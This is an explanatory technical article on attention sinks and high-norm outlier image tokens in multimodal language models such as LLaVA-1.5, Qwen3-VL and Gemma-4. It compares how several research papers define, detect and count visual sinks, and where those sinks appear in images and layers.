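# Attention sinks and high-norm outliers among image tokens in multimodal language models

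## What are attention sinks, and how do image patches enter a language model?

A multimodal language model takes an image and text as input and replies in text. Open models commonly combine a vision encoder, which turns the image into a list of vectors, with a language model, which processes those vectors and the input text as one sequence. Each position in that sequence is a token. In the language model, a mechanism called attention sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

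An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content warrants, almost regardless of which token is attending. In text-only language models, the main sink is usually the first token of the sequence. In multimodal models, a few image tokens, the vectors that represent patches of the image, are also sinks. Researchers call these visual sinks, and many of them have extreme numerical values. They matter in practice because, as *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) points out, people commonly treat a model's attention over an image as a record of where the model looks.

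### From image patches to tokens

Much of the research on visual sinks uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. Its vision encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. Over the encoder's 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026), every vector takes in information from all the others, so the output for a patch reflects both its own square and some of the rest of the image.

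A small network called the projector then maps each of the 576 outputs into the space that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single linear layer. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, replaced it with a two-layer network. The language model is Vicuna 1.5, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. After projection, an image token has the same shape as an embedded word, and the language model processes both with the same weights.

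*When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting input as a single sequence of system text, then image tokens, then the user's question. The image tokens are in raster order, left to right and then top to bottom, so the patch in row r and column c is number 24(r − 1) + c of the 576. Horizontal neighbours are adjacent in the sequence, while a patch and the one directly below it are 24 places apart.

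### Attention and the residual stream

The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 language-model layers. At every layer each token has a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. A layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Each block computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + F(\text{normalise}(h_{\text{old}}))$$

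This running sum is the residual stream. Since blocks only add to it, a very large number added by an early block persists until a later block adds its opposite. The norm of a hidden state is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A high-norm outlier is a token whose hidden state is much longer than those of its neighbours. The normalisation step rescales the hidden state to a standard length before the block uses it, so a huge hidden state does not by itself produce a huge input.

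An attention block contains many heads working in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. From the normalised hidden state of a token, a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v. The query of token i meets the key of every token j up to and including i, and the dot products (the logits) pass through the softmax function to become weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

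Here d is the number of entries in the key vector and o is the head's output for token i. The restriction to j ≤ i makes the attention causal, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. An attention map is the set of weights α from one text token to all the image tokens, overlaid on the image.

### Why softmax produces sinks

Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head must distribute all of its attention weight even when it has nothing useful to fetch. A head that links verbs to their subjects, for example, is in this position for most tokens. Unless the weight goes somewhere harmless, the head outputs an average of irrelevant values, which the block adds to the residual stream.

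In a simple example, a head has four ordinary tokens with scalar values 2, −1, 3 and 4. None matches the query, so all have logit 0. A second case adds a sink with logit 4 and value 0. A third case keeps the sink, but the third ordinary token now matches the query and has logit 7.

| | Value | No sink, no match | Sink, no match | Sink, third token matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0 | – | 93.2% | 4.7% |
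| Token 1 | 2 | 25% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Token 2 | −1 | 25% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Token 3 | 3 | 25% | 1.7% | 95.0% |
| Token 4 | 4 | 25% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| **Output** | | 2.0 | 0.14 | 2.85 |

Without the sink, the head adds 2.0 to the stream even when nothing matches the query. The sink reduces that to almost nothing, and it hardly interferes when there is a real match. A good sink therefore needs a key that scores well against most queries and a value close to zero.

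Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave this explanation when they named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run language models on very long texts while storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. With a window of 1,024 recent tokens, the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of Llama-2-13B rose to 5,158 once the opening tokens had dropped out. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the benefit came from the tokens' position rather than their content.

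Under causal attention, every later token can attend to the first one, which gives it an advantage as a sink. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) isolates this effect in a two-layer attention network with no positional encoding, trained on data without position bias. A sink still formed on the first token. When the mask instead let all later tokens attend to the first K tokens, and let those K tokens attend to one another, sinks formed across those K tokens.

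In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's key in Llama-3-8B is shorter than other keys but points in nearly the same direction as most queries, and the small angle more than makes up for the short length. The first token's value vector is also small. They concluded that the key works as a bias that absorbs spare attention, and tested this by training small models with one extra learned key per head, whose value they fixed at zero. In the standard model, 18% of heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In the model with the extra key, 73% of heads gave that much to the extra key and none did to the first token, which shows that a sink does not need to carry any content. The validation loss was practically the same.

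They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which doesn't require the attention weights to sum to one. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share of sink heads fell from 45% to about 2%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. This is fairly direct evidence for the softmax explanation, though the result may not carry over unchanged to much larger models.

Multimodal models inherit the text sink from the language model they build on. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) locates this sink at the most-attended template token before the image, usually the first token, and its key is the same for every image and question. The paper also reports that other tokens' keys have components along the direction of the sink's key, and that rescaling those components changes how attention is divided between image and question tokens.

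### Massive activations

In Llama-type models, attention sinks coincide with very large values in the hidden states. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of hidden-state entries are thousands of times larger than the rest. They define a massive activation as an entry whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, the largest reaches about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. Massive activations in that model occur in only two of the 4,096 coordinates (1415 and 2533), and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2, stay almost constant to layer 30 and then fade.

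The size of these entries barely depends on the input. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero at layer 2, average accuracy on five benchmarks dropped from 69% to 37% and perplexity went to infinity, but setting them to their usual average had no measurable effect. The entries thus serve as constants that the model stores in tokens with little meaning of their own. From the next layer on, attention concentrates on these tokens, and they add nearly the same thing to the output of every token that attends to them.

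Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how a first token develops massive activations. The token can attend only to itself, so early attention blocks apply the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt and push it towards one direction. An early feed-forward block then amplifies inputs along that direction, roughly in proportion to the square of their alignment with it. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary entries developed massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks develop them in a similar way because they attend heavily to themselves in early layers. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the trigger to the value of a single input coordinate of that feed-forward block.

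Normalisation links these high norms to attention. Dividing a token's vector by an enormous norm leaves every coordinate near zero except the few massive ones, whose ratios to one another are nearly the same across tokens. Very different tokens therefore become almost the same vector and have almost the same key. Attention heads can learn to match that key with most of their queries.

Researchers disagree about whether this collapse causes attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks are a downstream effect of the collapse and not an artefact of softmax, because they consistently appear in the layers after massive activations set in. The timing fits, but training experiments in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* count against this as a general explanation. In models with 7 billion parameters, adding a normalisation step at the end of each block reduced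 the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the proportion of sinks almost unchanged (46.0% before, 44.7% after). Letting the current hidden state reduce a head's output largely removed the sinks, as one would expect if sinks exist to suppress the output of idle heads.

GPT-2 forms sinks through a different mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces them to a learned query bias interacting with the positional encoding and the key projection, and observes that architectures lacking any one of these parts still have sinks. The simplest explanation is that softmax creates the need for a sink, and the mechanism that produces it depends on the architecture. In Llama 2, and therefore in LLaVA-1.5, that mechanism is massive activations.

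### High-norm patches in vision transformers

Vision encoders also have outliers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the output tokens from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels, had roughly ten times the usual norm. These outliers sat on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, typically plain background. A linear classifier could recover a patch's position from 42% of ordinary tokens but only 23% of outliers. When identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph from a single token, accuracy was 79% with outliers and 17% with ordinary tokens. Darcet and colleagues interpreted these results to mean that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

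To remedy this, they added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the encoder's input and discarded them at the output. Encoders trained this way had no outlier patches. On one test of finding objects without labels, DINOv2's score rose from 35 to 55, but the score of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, fell from 39 to 37.

Later work has questioned both the interpretation of registers and the need for retraining. Sun and colleagues replaced the contents of every register, at every layer, with an average over 10,000 images, and the largest DINOv2 model kept its accuracy of 87.0% on ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark. They interpret registers as similar to the constants in language models rather than as a memory. This is compatible with the earlier probing result, since a token can contain information that the network doesn't rely on. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained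 Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and adds registers at test time, without retraining, with results comparable to those of trained registers. How common outliers appear to be depends partly on how they are defined. Darcet and colleagues chose a norm threshold of 150 by hand for DINOv2, whereas *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the top 2% of norms in each model, which always selects some tokens.

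CLIP ViT-L, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, also has massive activations at patches that vary from image to image. Some of the 576 image tokens are therefore already outliers when they enter the language model. Choi and colleagues show that others become sinks only inside the language model.

### The same patches for "knife" and "cup"

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) maps attention from individual words to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B. For "bird", much of the attention fell on the bird, but the maps also showed high attention to patches unrelated to the word. These unrelated patches were the same for "knife" and "cup", and they stayed the same for every word of the instruction and the generated answer. In *SAGE* (2026), three different prompts about one image similarly drew attention to nearly identical regions at early and final layers.

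Image tokens come before the question, and causal attention only looks backwards, so the question can't change an image token's hidden state or key. The words "knife" and "cup" therefore meet the same image keys with different queries. A patch that attracts both words but is relevant to neither has a key that matches a wide range of queries, as the text sink's key does. Kang and colleagues found massive activations in the hidden states of those patches at coordinates 1415 and 2533, the same two as in the first token in the sequence.

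## How are visual sinks identified, and which models have them?

Papers use different rules to identify visual sinks among image tokens. Kang et al. and Choi et al. look for extreme values in a token's hidden state, while *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* measures how much attention the token receives. These rules can flag different tokens in the same image, so a count of visual sinks means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

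### The sink-dimension score

Coordinates 1415 and 2533 are the sink dimensions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the fixed coordinates in which its sinks have massive activations. Kang and colleagues score each token by its largest absolute value in the sink dimensions, divided by the root mean square of the whole hidden state:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i^2}}$$

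Here D is the number of coordinates in the hidden state x. A token with a score of 20 or more is a sink, and a sink that is an image token is a visual sink. The score is computed at each layer from the hidden state that enters it, so a token can be a sink at one layer and not at another.

The sink dimensions depend on the language model, and neither chat tuning nor training on images moved them in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Kang and colleagues used these dimensions for the six models they studied:

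| Multimodal model | Sink dimensions |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1415, 2533 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B, VILA-13B | 2100, 4743 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 458, 2570 |
| InternVL2-8B | 3584 |

To choose the threshold, they plotted each image token's score against the attention it received on 100 questions from MME, a benchmark of perception and reasoning about images. The tokens with high attention formed two groups, one with low scores and one with high scores, and a threshold of 20 separates them. They also tried other thresholds on random 10% samples of several benchmarks, and 20 gave the best accuracy for their method of redirecting attention. This second test is weaker support for the definition because it measures how well the correction works, not whether the flagged tokens are sinks.

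Dividing by the root mean square makes the score independent of the vector's size. The squared score equals D times the fraction of the vector's squared length that lies in the sink dimension. For a vector with 4,096 coordinates, a score of 20 therefore means that one coordinate accounts for about 10% of the squared length, and no token can score more than 64.

Three made-up tokens with 4,096 coordinates show what the score picks up:

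| Token | Value in the sink dimension | Value in every other coordinate | Norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 64 | 1 |
| One large coordinate | 100 | 1 | 119 | 54 |
| Ordinary, ten times larger | 10 | 10 | 640 | 1 |

The token with one large coordinate scores 54, well above the threshold. The enlarged token has a norm more than five times as high, but it scores the same as the ordinary token because all its coordinates grew by the same factor.

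The sink-dimension score can miss encoder-born sinks, the image tokens that are already outliers when they leave the vision encoder. In the encoder, their extreme values are concentrated in one coordinate. Choi and colleagues observed that LLaVA-1.5's projector spreads those values across many coordinates, so the tokens enter the language model with a high norm but no single spike, like the third token in the table.

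A high score does not by itself make a token an attention sink in the ordinary sense, because the score can also flag tokens that attract little attention. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that some of their visual sinks have low attention weights. They kept these tokens on the grounds that a token with little attention hardly affects the output, and that choice is reasonable for their experiments.

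### Raw thresholds in the encoder and the language model

Choi and colleagues leave out the division. In their rule, a token with hidden state h is a sink if its absolute value in a sink dimension reaches a threshold τ:

$$\max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} |h_d| \ge \tau$$

They first apply this rule in the vision encoder, to catch the spike before the projector spreads it out. The encoder has its own sink dimension, which is coordinate 650 in CLIP ViT-L/14. An image token that passes the threshold just before the projector is an encoder-born sink and keeps that label at every layer of the language model. They then apply the rule at each language-model layer, using the language model's sink dimensions. A token that passes at a layer but did not pass in the encoder is a language-model-born sink at that layer.

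The thresholds differ between networks because the activations are on different scales:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP |
| Sink dimension in the encoder | 650 | 1076 |
| Threshold in the encoder | 60 | 40 |
| Language model | Llama 2 | Qwen2 |
| Sink dimensions in the language model | 1415, 2533 | 458, 2570 |
| Threshold in the language model | 20 | 50 |

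The threshold of 20 for LLaVA-1.5 is a raw activation value, so it isn't comparable to the 20 in the sink-dimension score. In practice, Choi and colleagues relied mainly on one coordinate per language model, coordinate 2533 in Llama 2 and coordinate 458 in Qwen2.

The thresholds were chosen from histograms of activations for 300 images from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, ordinary tokens stayed below about 50 and sinks were above about 70, so any threshold between those values would select nearly the same tokens. The gap was similarly clear in the language model, where most image tokens were below about 10.

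Of the 576 image tokens per image in LLaVA-1.5-7B, these thresholds classified an average of 2.6 as encoder-born sinks and about 7 per layer as language-model-born sinks. The rest were ordinary. However, the histogram for layer 2 of the language model contains 2,744 tokens above the threshold, or about nine per image. The difference could be encoder-born sinks that also pass the language model's threshold but are left out of the average of seven. If so, a test inside the language model can still detect some encoder-born sinks after they pass through the projector.

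A raw threshold is harder to apply across layers when hidden states grow with depth, as they do in Qwen2, the language model in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Ordinary image tokens in that model stayed below about 15 at layer 5 but reached about 40 by layer 14, close to the threshold of 50. The division in Kang and colleagues' score would cancel growth that affects all coordinates equally. This makes a single threshold easier to use across layers, but it also prevents the score from detecting uniformly large tokens.

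### One hundred times the uniform share

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* defines sinks by the attention they receive. For each image token j, it averages the attention from all question tokens and all heads at a layer, which gives a value a. It then divides this by the total for the image:

$$r_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{m \in \text{image}} a_m}$$

The result r is the token's in-image attention share. If the question attended equally to all n image tokens, each would have a share of 1/n. A visual sink is an image token outside the object in question whose share is at least 100 times this equal share (n · r ≥ 100).

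The last condition requires images in which someone has marked the object. The paper uses V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs, where a box around each object covers 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens. Without the box, the rule would also count as sinks any tokens that attract attention because they help answer the question. In the upper half of InternVL3-8B's layers, 85% of the tokens that received more than 100 times uniform attention were inside the box, compared with 5% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

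The rule depends heavily on the number of image tokens, because 100 times uniform is a larger share of the attention when there are fewer tokens to divide it among:

| Image tokens | Example | Share a sink needs | Most sinks possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | LLaVA-1.5 | 17% | 5 |
| 1,080 | Gemma-4 on V* | 9% | 10 |
| 3,300 | Qwen3-VL on V* | 3% | 33 |
| 12,400 | Qwen3-VL on 8K images | 0.8% | 124 |

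Under this rule, LLaVA-1.5 can't have more than five sinks per layer, because it has 576 image tokens and six sinks would need more than 100% of the in-image attention. Choi and colleagues counted nearly ten by looking at activations. The required share rises as the number of image tokens falls, so a token with 10% of the in-image attention would be a strong sink in Qwen3-VL but not a sink in LLaVA-1.5. The paper warns about this effect in an experiment that reduced Gemma-4's image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, which raised the required share from 9% to 38%.

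An attention-based rule could also identify different sinks depending on the question, while a rule based on hidden states can't, because the question doesn't affect an image token's hidden state. In practice, replacing the V* question with a generic prompt changed the set of late-layer sinks only modestly. The overlap between the two sets (the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either) was 0.73 to 0.92.

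This rule's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on any assumption about what causes a sink, so it can serve as a reference for testing whether a token's internal properties predict that it will attract attention.

### Six detectors compared

The same paper ran that test on ten models. It scored every image token on six features and checked how well each feature separated visual sinks, as defined by attention, from the other image tokens.

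Three of the features are the norms of a token's hidden state, value vector and key vector. Based on sinks in text-only models, a visual sink might have a large hidden-state norm but small value and key norms. A fourth feature is the spread of the token's attention logits across question tokens, which should be small if a sink's key acts as a constant bias.

The other two features compare an image token's key with the text sink's key. In models built on Qwen3 or Mistral, the text sink is the first token in the sequence. In InternVL3-8B, which is built on Qwen2.5, it is a line break in the system prompt, and in Gemma-4 it is a marker that opens a turn. The raw cosine measures the angle between the two keys directly. The centred cosine first subtracts the average image key:

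$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_t - \bar{k})}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k} \rVert \, \lVert k_t - \bar{k} \rVert}$$

Here k_j is the key of image token j, k_t is the key of the text sink, and k̄ is the mean key of all image tokens. Many models share keys between groups of heads, so the paper computes this for each set of keys and averages the results.

Subtracting the mean image key removes what all image keys share. Suppose the image keys average (10, 0) and the text sink's key is (10, 5). An ordinary image key of (11, 0) has a raw cosine of 0.89 with the text sink, not far from the 0.997 of a visual sink with key (10, 4). After subtraction, the ordinary key becomes (1, 0), the visual sink's key becomes (0, 4) and the text sink's key becomes (0, 5). The cosine with the text sink is then 0 for the ordinary key and 1 for the visual sink.

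The table below reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink ranks above a randomly chosen other image token. A useless feature scores 50%, and a score far below 50% means that sinks tend to rank below other image tokens. The mean and minimum cover the seven models with strong visual sinks. Four of these use full attention, in which every layer can attend to the whole preceding sequence, and the other three are versions of Gemma-4.

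| Feature expected of a sink | Mean AUC | Minimum AUC | Range in the four full-attention models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hidden state | 80.1% | 25.0% | 99–100% |
| Short value | 72.0% | 8.0% | 100% |
| Short key | 77.4% | 49.0% | 72–100% |
| Small logit spread | 78.4% | 65.0% | 69–100% |
| High raw key cosine | 99.0% | 94.0% | 100% |
| High centred key cosine | 99.9% | 99.0% | 100% |

Only the centred cosine reached 99% in every model. The median cosine of the sinks was between 0.95 and 1.00 in the full-attention models and between 0.56 and 0.87 in Gemma-4, while most other image tokens had cosines near zero. Experiments that change the keys, described in a later section, support the view that this alignment causes the attention.

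All six minimums come from Gemma-4. The hidden-state norm scored 93% in Gemma-4-12B but only 44% in Gemma-4-E4B and 25% in Gemma-4-E2B, the two smaller versions. The norms of Gemma-4's sinks stayed within a factor of two of the median image token at every layer, so a norm-based detector had little difference to detect. Their value vectors were also ordinary in size. In Gemma-4-E2B, ranking tokens from shortest to longest value vector put the sinks near the bottom, which explains the AUC of 8%.

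Key length identified sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, but the sinks had some of the shortest keys in the image. This is surprising because Choi and colleagues attribute the attention that sinks receive to large key norms. It matches the short first-token key that Gu and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. In these models, the key's direction explains the attention better than its length.

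The comparison favors features based on keys over those based on hidden states when attention defines the sinks, because attention weights are computed from keys. This can't fully explain the results, since key length and logit spread also depend on keys and performed much worse. In Gemma-4-E4B and Gemma-4-E2B, the late layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers, so the test compared attention at layer 36 with keys and values first computed at layer 24 for E4B, and attention at layer 28 with those first computed at layer 15 for E2B.

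The paper also presents the hidden-state norm as the signature that Kang and colleagues used, but they used the sink-dimension score, which is a different measure. A hidden state with an ordinary norm can have 10% of its squared norm in one coordinate, which is enough for a sink-dimension score of 20. The norm fails to identify sinks in Gemma-4, which shows that they are not high-norm outliers but doesn't directly show how the sink-dimension score would perform there.

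Other tokens can also outrank the sinks when the AUC is high. Among 3,300 tokens, a sink can rank 30th and the AUC can still round to 100%. A stricter measure is the fraction of sinks among the top k tokens, where k is the number of sinks in the image. By this measure, the centred cosine scored between 95% and 100% in the four full-attention models. In Gemma-4, it scored 61% for the 12B version, 18% for E4B and 7% for E2B, because many other tokens had keys even closer to the text sink's. The hidden-state norm scored 0% in Pixtral-12B despite an AUC of 100%, because a few tokens at the image border had larger norms than the sink, even though the sink had a massive activation.

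Using the centred cosine as a rule in its own right requires a threshold, which the paper set at 0.5. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this selected about seven tokens per image. Four were sinks by the attention rule, and the other three received between 10 and 100 times the uniform share of attention, with keys just as closely aligned to the text sink's. The attention rule's cutoff of 100 times the uniform share therefore separates tokens that otherwise look alike. Lower thresholds let in ordinary tokens, raising the number selected to 17 per image at 0.4 and 84 at 0.3. In Pixtral-12B, a threshold of 0.5 selected about ten tokens around the model's one sink, and only values above 0.8 isolated it.

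### Which models have strong visual sinks

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* also provides the most systematic count, applying the attention rule to ten open models from four families. For each model, it reports the layer where visual sinks have the largest combined share of in-image attention, excluding the first quarter of the layers. The researchers repeated the count on 50 images from each of the 4K and 8K versions of HR-Bench, a set of high-resolution photographs.

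| Model | Language model | Sinks per image (V*) | Share of in-image attention (V*) | Share (4K) | Share (8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 2.6 | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% | 69% | 71% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 2.7 | 66% | 66% | 67% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 63% | 62% | 62% |
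| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% | 41% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12% | 17% | 20% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% | 7% | 4% |

Visual sinks are few but can receive most of the attention to an image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four of 3,300 tokens received two thirds of the attention from the question to the image. In Pixtral-12B, one token received three quarters of it, about 2,100 times an even share.

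The vision encoder alone doesn't determine whether a model has strong sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same encoder, but sinks received 2% of the in-image attention in the first and 24% in the second. The most obvious difference is the language model, which is Qwen2.5 in InternVL3-8B and Qwen3 in InternVL3.5-8B, though their training also differs.

Model size is a less reliable guide to sink strength. The paper concludes that smaller models in a family have weaker sinks, and the 2B versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 fit this pattern. But the sinks of Qwen3-VL-4B took a larger share of attention than those of Qwen3-VL-8B, and in Gemma-4 the sinks of the smallest version took the largest share of all.

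The figures for Gemma-4 apply to only some of its layers. Most of its layers use a sliding window, in which each token can attend only to a limited stretch of the sequence just before it. Strong visual sinks appeared in these layers, where the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. In the layers with full attention, no image token received a large share of the attention.

The paper calls a model sink-bearing if visual sinks take more than 15% of the in-image attention at the reported layer. Seven of the ten models meet this threshold on V*. The paper uses the cut-off only to organise its analysis and notes that models below it may still have a few weak sinks. Any cut-off between 12% and 24% would give the same seven models on V*, while 10% would add Qwen3-VL-2B and 25% would remove InternVL3.5-8B. The gap between InternVL3.5-8B at 24% and Gemma-4-12B at 63% is much wider,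 so the case for strong sinks is clearest for the top six models.

Qwen3-VL-2B also changes category depending on the images. Its share rose from 12% on V* to 17% on the 4K photographs and 20% on the 8K ones, which puts it above the cut-off. Part of this rise may come from the definition of a sink. The high-resolution photographs have about 12,000 image tokens, so a token counts as a sink with only 0.8% of the in-image attention, compared with 3% on V*. The number of sinks per image rose from 2.7 to between 5.5 and 6.4. HR-Bench also has no boxes around the objects the question is about, so some of the tokens counted there may belong to those objects. This could account for some of the increase in InternVL3-8B, where most tokens above 100 times uniform on V* were inside the box.

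Excluding the first quarter of the layers also affects the classification. Every model, including the three classed as sink-free, had tokens in its earliest layers that received more than 100 times uniform attention. The paper excludes these layers because the models' attention rarely falls on the relevant object that early. If they were included, the reported layer would move to layer 1 in Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, layer 3 in InternVL3-8B and layer 8 in Gemma-4-12B. The 8% for InternVL3.5-2B comes from one token at layer 7, the first layer counted. That token's key was not aligned with the text sink's (centred cosine of −0.03), and the token was no longer a sink at layer 8.

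Neither Kang and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues studied any of the ten models. The closest comparison is between related models, and it shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Both groups found image tokens with massive activations in models built on Qwen2, while InternVL3-8B, built on its successor Qwen2.5, has almost no visual sinks under the attention rule. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the newer paper did not count tokens with large values in InternVL3-8B's sink dimensions, and a token can have such values without attracting 100 times its share of attention.

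## Where in the image and at which layers do visual sinks appear?

Researchers often describe visual sinks as background patches. Kang and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B with Pascal-VOC and MS-COCO, two datasets in which annotators have outlined the objects in each photograph. Over 90% of the sinks fell outside the outlines. But most of a typical photograph is background, so most patches would fall there by chance:

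| | Pascal-VOC | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks in the background | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| All image tokens in the background | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| Sinks on an object | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| All image tokens on an object | 17.1% | 9.5% |

Sinks are in the background more often than image tokens in general, by 7.6 percentage points on Pascal-VOC and 3.2 on MS-COCO. On Pascal-VOC, about 17% of all patches are on objects, compared with about 10% of sinks. But being in the background hardly identifies a sink, because about 480 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens on that dataset are background and only about ten are sinks.

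"Background" here means everything outside the annotated outlines, including things the annotators had no category for. A background patch can be full of detail, such as part of a crowded bookshelf, so this is a looser property than the one Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2, where outliers sat on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

Position could also explain some of the excess. Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, so patches near the edge are more often background. If sinks were more common near the edges for reasons unrelated to content, they would also fall on background more often. Comparing sinks with ordinary tokens at the same grid positions would separate the two explanations.

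The attention rule in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* excludes tokens on the queried object by definition, so it can't show whether sinks appear there.

### Positions on the grid

Causal attention favours the first token in text-only models, but this is weak support for another common claim, that visual sinks come early in raster order. The text sink usually precedes the image and already has the advantage of coming first. The question follows the whole image, so it can attend to the last patch as easily as to the first.

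There is little direct evidence on which image positions become sinks. Kang and colleagues compared sinks with object outlines, and *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* compared them with target boxes, but neither reports how often each grid position becomes a sink. The remaining evidence consists of a few findings about fixed positions, similar vectors and image borders.

Pixtral-12B is the clearest case of a positional effect inside the language model. Its single sink stays at a fixed grid position in every layer after the first few, which is hard to explain by image content because content varies between photographs. However, a fixed position is not necessarily an early one. The Qwen3-based models in the same comparison also have several sinks per image, with no reported fixed position.

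Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, compared image tokens from different photographs in LLaVA-1.5-7B just after the projector, before the language model had processed them. The tokens that later became sinks in the language model already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 across images. For encoder-born sinks, which they identified by a norm above 75 in CLIP's last layer, they averaged the sinks in each of 1,000 images and found similarities above 0.99 between the averages.

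These figures describe the tokens' vectors and don't show where the tokens are in the image, since two photographs can produce nearly the same vector at opposite corners of the grid. The result refines the idea of a sink that originates in the language model, because such a token can have an ordinary norm and still be recognisable by its direction before the model's first layer.

Fan and colleagues also describe a large group of "dead" tokens that vary little between images, as sinks do, but attract minimal attention. Similarity across images is therefore not enough to identify a sink. Sinks and dead tokens together made up about 40% of the image tokens, and only a few of these were sinks.

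Image borders also attract attention, though the available measurement doesn't show where sinks lie. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* altered the sinks' keys to remove their extra attention, then located the most-attended remaining token. In the late layers of every model tested, this token was in an outermost row or column several times more often than expected by chance. Those rows and columns hold about 7% of the tokens in a square grid of 3,300.

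The border effect, which concerns the tokens that stand out once the sinks are gone, was strongest in Pixtral-12B. That model inserts a marker between rows of patches, and the image tokens beside the marker have keys that resemble the text sink's, though not closely enough for the paper's edit to alter them. The effect also varies with depth. In Qwen3-VL, the border rate was at chance in the two middle layers that the researchers use to read attention maps.

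### Constant positions in video models

Video models provide the most precise evidence of fixed positions, but it concerns the vision encoder. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tango*, studied how to discard redundant patches from video frames before they reach the language model. They ranked patches by the attention they receive inside SigLIP, the vision encoder of LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Over 100 videos, patch 28 nearly always ranked first (average rank 1.28, standard deviation 0.67). In LLaVA-Video-7B, the top patch was number 26.

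These constant outliers sit at the corners of the frame, usually on background. Yin and colleagues traced them to the position embeddings, learned vectors, one of which the encoder adds to each patch according to its place on the grid. A few of these vectors have exceptionally high norms, and residual connections carry them into later layers. The encoder adds the same vector at the same place in every frame, so the outliers don't move when the content changes.

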